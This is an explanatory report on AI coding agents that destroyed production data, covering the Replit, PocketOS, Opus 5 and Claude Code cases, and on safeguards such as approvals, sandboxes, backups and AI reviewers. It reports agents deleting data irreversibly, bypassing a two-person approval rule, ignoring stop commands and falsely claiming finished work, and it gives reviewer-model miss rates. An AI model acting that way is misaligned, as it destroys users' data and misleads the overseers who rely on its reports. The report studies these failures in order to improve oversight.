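When a language model explains why it ran a command, it writes the explanation after the event, the same way it writes anything else. It can draw on the conversation and the commands it has run, if they are still in the text it is processing. But it has no dependable record of the computation that led to a particular command, so it produces a plausible explanation, much as it might for somebody else's behaviour. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, telling users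 what they seem to want to hear.

The wording of a question can also shape an agent's answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin accused the agent, in the question itself, of wiping the whole database during the freeze without his permission. An agent that simply agreed would produce something close to a confession, whatever had caused the deletion.

Comparing the agents' claims with other evidence gives mixed results:

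| Agent's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Replit: every version of the database was gone | False, because the rollback worked |
| Replit: it panicked when its queries returned no data | None for the panic |
| PocketOS: nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane says the same |
| PocketOS: it broke its rule on destructive commands | Doubtful, because the quoted rule covered git commands |
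| PocketOS: it assumed the deletion would affect only staging | None |

The last claim matters most for understanding the PocketOS deletion. If it is true, the agent made a mode error, giving a command that would have been acceptable in staging but was disastrous in production. That is plausible, and Railway accepts something similar in its account. However, Futurism cautions that Crane's version relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis. The deletion request and the token are much better established, because Railway confirmed both.

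Investigators can still use a confession to decide what to check. For example, the agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. A complete session log would show whether it had opened the documentation, though it could not confirm the agent's claim that it "guessed".

### Incidents in the second half of 2026

The most serious reported loss of this kind in the second half of 2026 was a finished season of television. By October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* had described how an agent with access to the production server erased months of work, leaving the show unable to air. If the report is accurate, the damage was worse than in either earlier case, since Lemkin and Crane both got their data back. The agent may not have been a coding agent, but it too had unsupervised access to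 the only usable copy.

A closer parallel to PocketOS came in July. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only some of the data. Opus 5 was newer and more capable than the model at PocketOS but still made this kind of error, though a single case does not show whether such errors had become rarer.

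In another case, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders elsewhere on the computer. A program that deletes what appears to be inside a junction can destroy files far from the folder it was supposed to clear. Ordinary scripts can make the same mistake, so this failure is weaker evidence about the model's judgement than the other two.

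### How common such failures are

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a reason to look for such cases and publicise them. The count shows that the Replit and PocketOS deletions were not isolated accidents, but it does not measure the risk in a typical coding session.

To calculate that risk, we would need to know how many sessions passed without incident. If the 188 cases came from a million sessions, the rate would be about one in 5,300, and a company whose agents ran 1,000 sessions a day would expect a damaging incident roughly every five days. If they came from a billion sessions, the rate would be about one in 5.3 million, and the same company would expect an incident roughly every 15 years.

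Public reports also give a distorted sample. A company that restores a database from a backup has little reason to announce it, so many incidents probably go uncounted. The cases that do become public tend to involve large losses or memorable confessions. Complete logs from a large, representative set of real sessions, including uneventful ones, would give a better estimate of how often such incidents happen. Researchers would also have to count destructive commands that did no lasting harm, because the damage a command does depends partly on the company's backups.

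The rate would also depend on what the agents could access. Most coding sessions may pose no threat to live data because the agent works on a copy and has no production credentials. If so, an average over all sessions would understate the danger to someone like Crane, whose agent could find a powerful token in an unrelated file.

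## Safeguards for AI agents: approval steps, limits and the ability to undo

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not ask anyone first. An approval step would have let Jer Crane refuse, but only if he had read the request before approving it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic has published figures on how people handle these requests.

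### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The company suspects approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.5% of all requests.

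In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one approval request was changed partway through a coding session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so they do not easily explain the decline. Another caveat is that Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product.

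Users also change how they supervise agents over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

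Anthropic concludes, perhaps correctly, that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But the interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch a harmful command before it ran, because most had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

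### What developers check instead

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. It reports that these developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into agreeing a plan with it beforehand and checking the result afterwards.

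Many developers took shortcuts when they checked the agent's work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some simply trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if their answers agreed. Others were stricter, including one who read every line of code that would go into a larger system.

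Complaints from other users show why the shortcuts are risky. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to find and sort 6,623 descriptions of agent failures on Reddit. In 11.5%, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it reported actions it never took. One user found that one of 15 files was unchanged, although the agent had reported changing it. People tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, so these percentages do not show how often agents fail. In a separate survey, the failures that 73 users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

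### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to AI agents. They argue that the longer people oversee agents, the more their skills fade and the worse they may become at overseeing.

AI agents add a risk that the automated plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more such plans, which are even harder to check properly.

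Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both software and working practices:

- Agents could present related actions together as one batch, and ask users to record their own view before showing a recommendation.
- Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who reviews an action should not be someone who benefits from its approval.
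- Managers could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them.

The last proposal would measure oversight directly, but its proposers acknowledge that it is also workplace surveillance. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up.

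The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its evidence that skills decline comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from users' own accounts. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so it suggests fatigue rather than lost skill. The difference matters because a break can relieve fatigue but cannot restore a skill that has gone unused for a year.

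### The case for rare, targeted review

The opposing view is that human review can work if it is infrequent, focuses on high-stakes actions and allows enough time. Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its best evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to take a single action, so they evidently read the plans. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

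A hypothetical example shows why the number of reviews matters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a reviewer checks them all. If the reviewer catches 40% of the harmful actions, about the share of silent errors that programmers fixed in the 2026 coding-agent study, three still get through each day. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, more than four do.

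Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 actions cannot be undone, and that the reviewer checks just those. The reviewer still has 200 minutes a day, so each check can take longer. The table is based on the assumptions that harmful actions are equally common among actions that can and cannot be undone, and that the extra time raises the catch rate to 90%.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review only the 20 |
|---|---|---|
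| Time per action | 12 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Share of harmful actions caught, among those reviewed | 40% | 90% |
| Harmful actions that get through | 3 a day | About 4.9 a day |
| Harmful actions that get through and cannot be undone | One every 17 days | One every 100 days |

Targeted review therefore lets more errors through but fewer permanent ones. It is the better choice only if the company can find and reverse the remaining errors before they do much damage. The reviewer would also see a harmful action only about once every ten days, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch could help them stay alert.

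Real agents may take even fewer irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of almost a million actions by agents that used Claude, and it labeled 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a model can misjudge what an action will do, so it is safer to have ordinary software identify irreversible commands, such as any request to delete storage, whatever the agent expects them to affect.

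### Safeguards that do not depend on attention

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents involving AI agents, a term they used broadly enough to include chatbots. They found that people's ability to see, stop and undo a failure depended on how somebody had set up the agent, as well as on the model. Six common safeguards belong to that set-up and keep working when nobody is watching:

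| Safeguard | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Useful work may stop halfway | Harm that costs little money |
| Narrow permissions | Somebody must set up access for each new job | Harmful actions that the permissions allow |
| Delayed deletion | Storage, and slower removal of sensitive data | Overwritten data and other ways of deleting |
| Separate backup | Storage, and practice at restoring | Recent changes, sent emails and payments |
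| Comparison of outputs with inputs | A new check for each kind of task | Anything the check does not cover |
| Automatic stop | Interruptions from false alarms | A single harmful action that finishes at once |

#### Spending caps

A payment service or model provider can keep a running total of what an agent has spent and refuse any request that would exceed a set cap. The US Market Access Rule requires brokers to enforce a similar limit on share orders. A cap works without determining whether the agent is doing anything useful. This matters because continuing to run without making progress was the most common failure in the Reddit posts, at 15.4%. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one user's report of an agent that "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times".

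A spending cap has to cover all of a company's agents together. If 50 agents each have a daily cap of $100, they can still spend $5,000 a day. There is little public evidence on how often caps have stopped runaway agents.

#### Narrow permissions

Claude Code has an optional sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system. The agent can change files in its own workspace, but the sandbox blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes sandboxing as setting boundaries within which the agent can work freely. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% (InfoQ, 2026). Having fewer requests also makes the remaining ones easier to review.

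The main drawback of limits is the work of maintaining them. Each new capability needs its own settings, and an agent that needs the network cannot stay fully isolated. Users often avoid this work by granting the agent too much access. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything the user can.

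An agent can also inherit access that nobody meant to give it. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, picked up an engineer's elevated permissions. Wang and colleagues report that it bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The rule was not a hard limit, because the engineer's permissions were enough to get around it. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* recommends asking on whose behalf an agent acts, whether it can change data or only read it, and how much damage it could do.

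#### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a service hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. PocketOS lost its database because Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover requests from software. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April 2026, another customer had lost a storage volume because of the same gap, according to *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum.

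A computer's recycle bin can restore deleted files only if they were sent there first. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire section of a user's drive. Wang and colleagues note that its command bypassed the recycle bin and that attempts to recover the files largely failed.

A separate backup can restore data after any kind of deletion, provided that the backup exists and the agent cannot delete it too. The Railway customer who complained in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* had not switched backups on and believed that the cheaper plan did not include them. Railway's support bot replied that the plan did include them.

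A backup restores only the data it contains. A company that backs up its database once a day can lose up to 24 hours of changes, and restoring the database does not recall emails an agent has sent.

#### Comparing outputs with inputs

Knight Capital could have caught its faulty program by comparing the orders the program sent out with the orders it had received. A shop could run a similar check on an agent that handles refunds, making sure that each refund matches a real order and does not exceed what the customer paid. The check should use the shop's own records, because the agent's report of its work may be wrong.

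*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the results of tests the agents could not see. One agent, OpenCode, reported that its single test had passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests. Claude Code, in contrast, began one message by saying that it had not written the two required functions. Running tests was not enough to prevent false reports. Codex CLI ran its tests before every final message but still claimed to have finished work that failed the hidden test.

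A check also has to cover the failure it is meant to catch. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote login code that let in the people it should have blocked, and the error reached more than 170 apps. A test with an authorised user might have missed the error, which a test with an unauthorised user would have exposed.

#### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts an agent when it crosses a threshold, such as a set number of failed attempts. If Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to ask its user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session.

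A mechanism for stopping an agent has to work from outside it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built on OpenClaw that began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Ending the program or withdrawing its access to the account does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But a rule that stops an agent after repeated failures would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the agent needed only one successful request to delete it.

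### A second AI model as reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace approval requests with auto mode as Claude Code's default for most individual users and small teams. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit its own project without review, but an AI model reviews its other, riskier actions. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, then reconsiders more carefully if it would block it. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

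Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, it would catch about four of the five harmful actions in the example and also block about four harmless ones. A person who checked only the blocked actions would read about eight instead of 1,000, and about half of those eight would be harmful.

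Auto mode also did much better than people in the experiment with 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. The evidence from everyday use is less clear. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, which could account for some of the gap.

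In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

#### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If one misses 60% of harmful actions, the other misses 17%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 10% of harmful actions will get past both.

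The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that even people and a model make some of the same mistakes. People refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 out of 116). Combining the two would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to only 89.6%.

Two related models may share more weaknesses. In Anthropic's shop, Claudius and its AI chief executive ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. The reviewer in auto mode is also a Claude model. It missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The difference may be partly because the reviewer shares some of the agent's misjudgements, but the two tests also involved different kinds of action.

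Anthropic shows the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Hiding the agent's own messages reduces one source of shared error, because the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it also saw those messages and the results of the agent's actions. Hiding the messages does not help when neither model knows a relevant fact, such as which database holds live customer records. A reviewing model from another company might have different gaps, but agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than a test of the result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

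### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or public benefits. This category would include an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not most coding and shopping agents.

The duty requires more than a button to approve or refuse. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Under the Act, overseers must also guard against automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the duty to conflict with the time-saving shortcuts they found among developers.

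The oversight duty was due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies could use the extra time to measure whether their reviewers catch planted errors, because a record of approvals would show only that somebody had clicked to approve.
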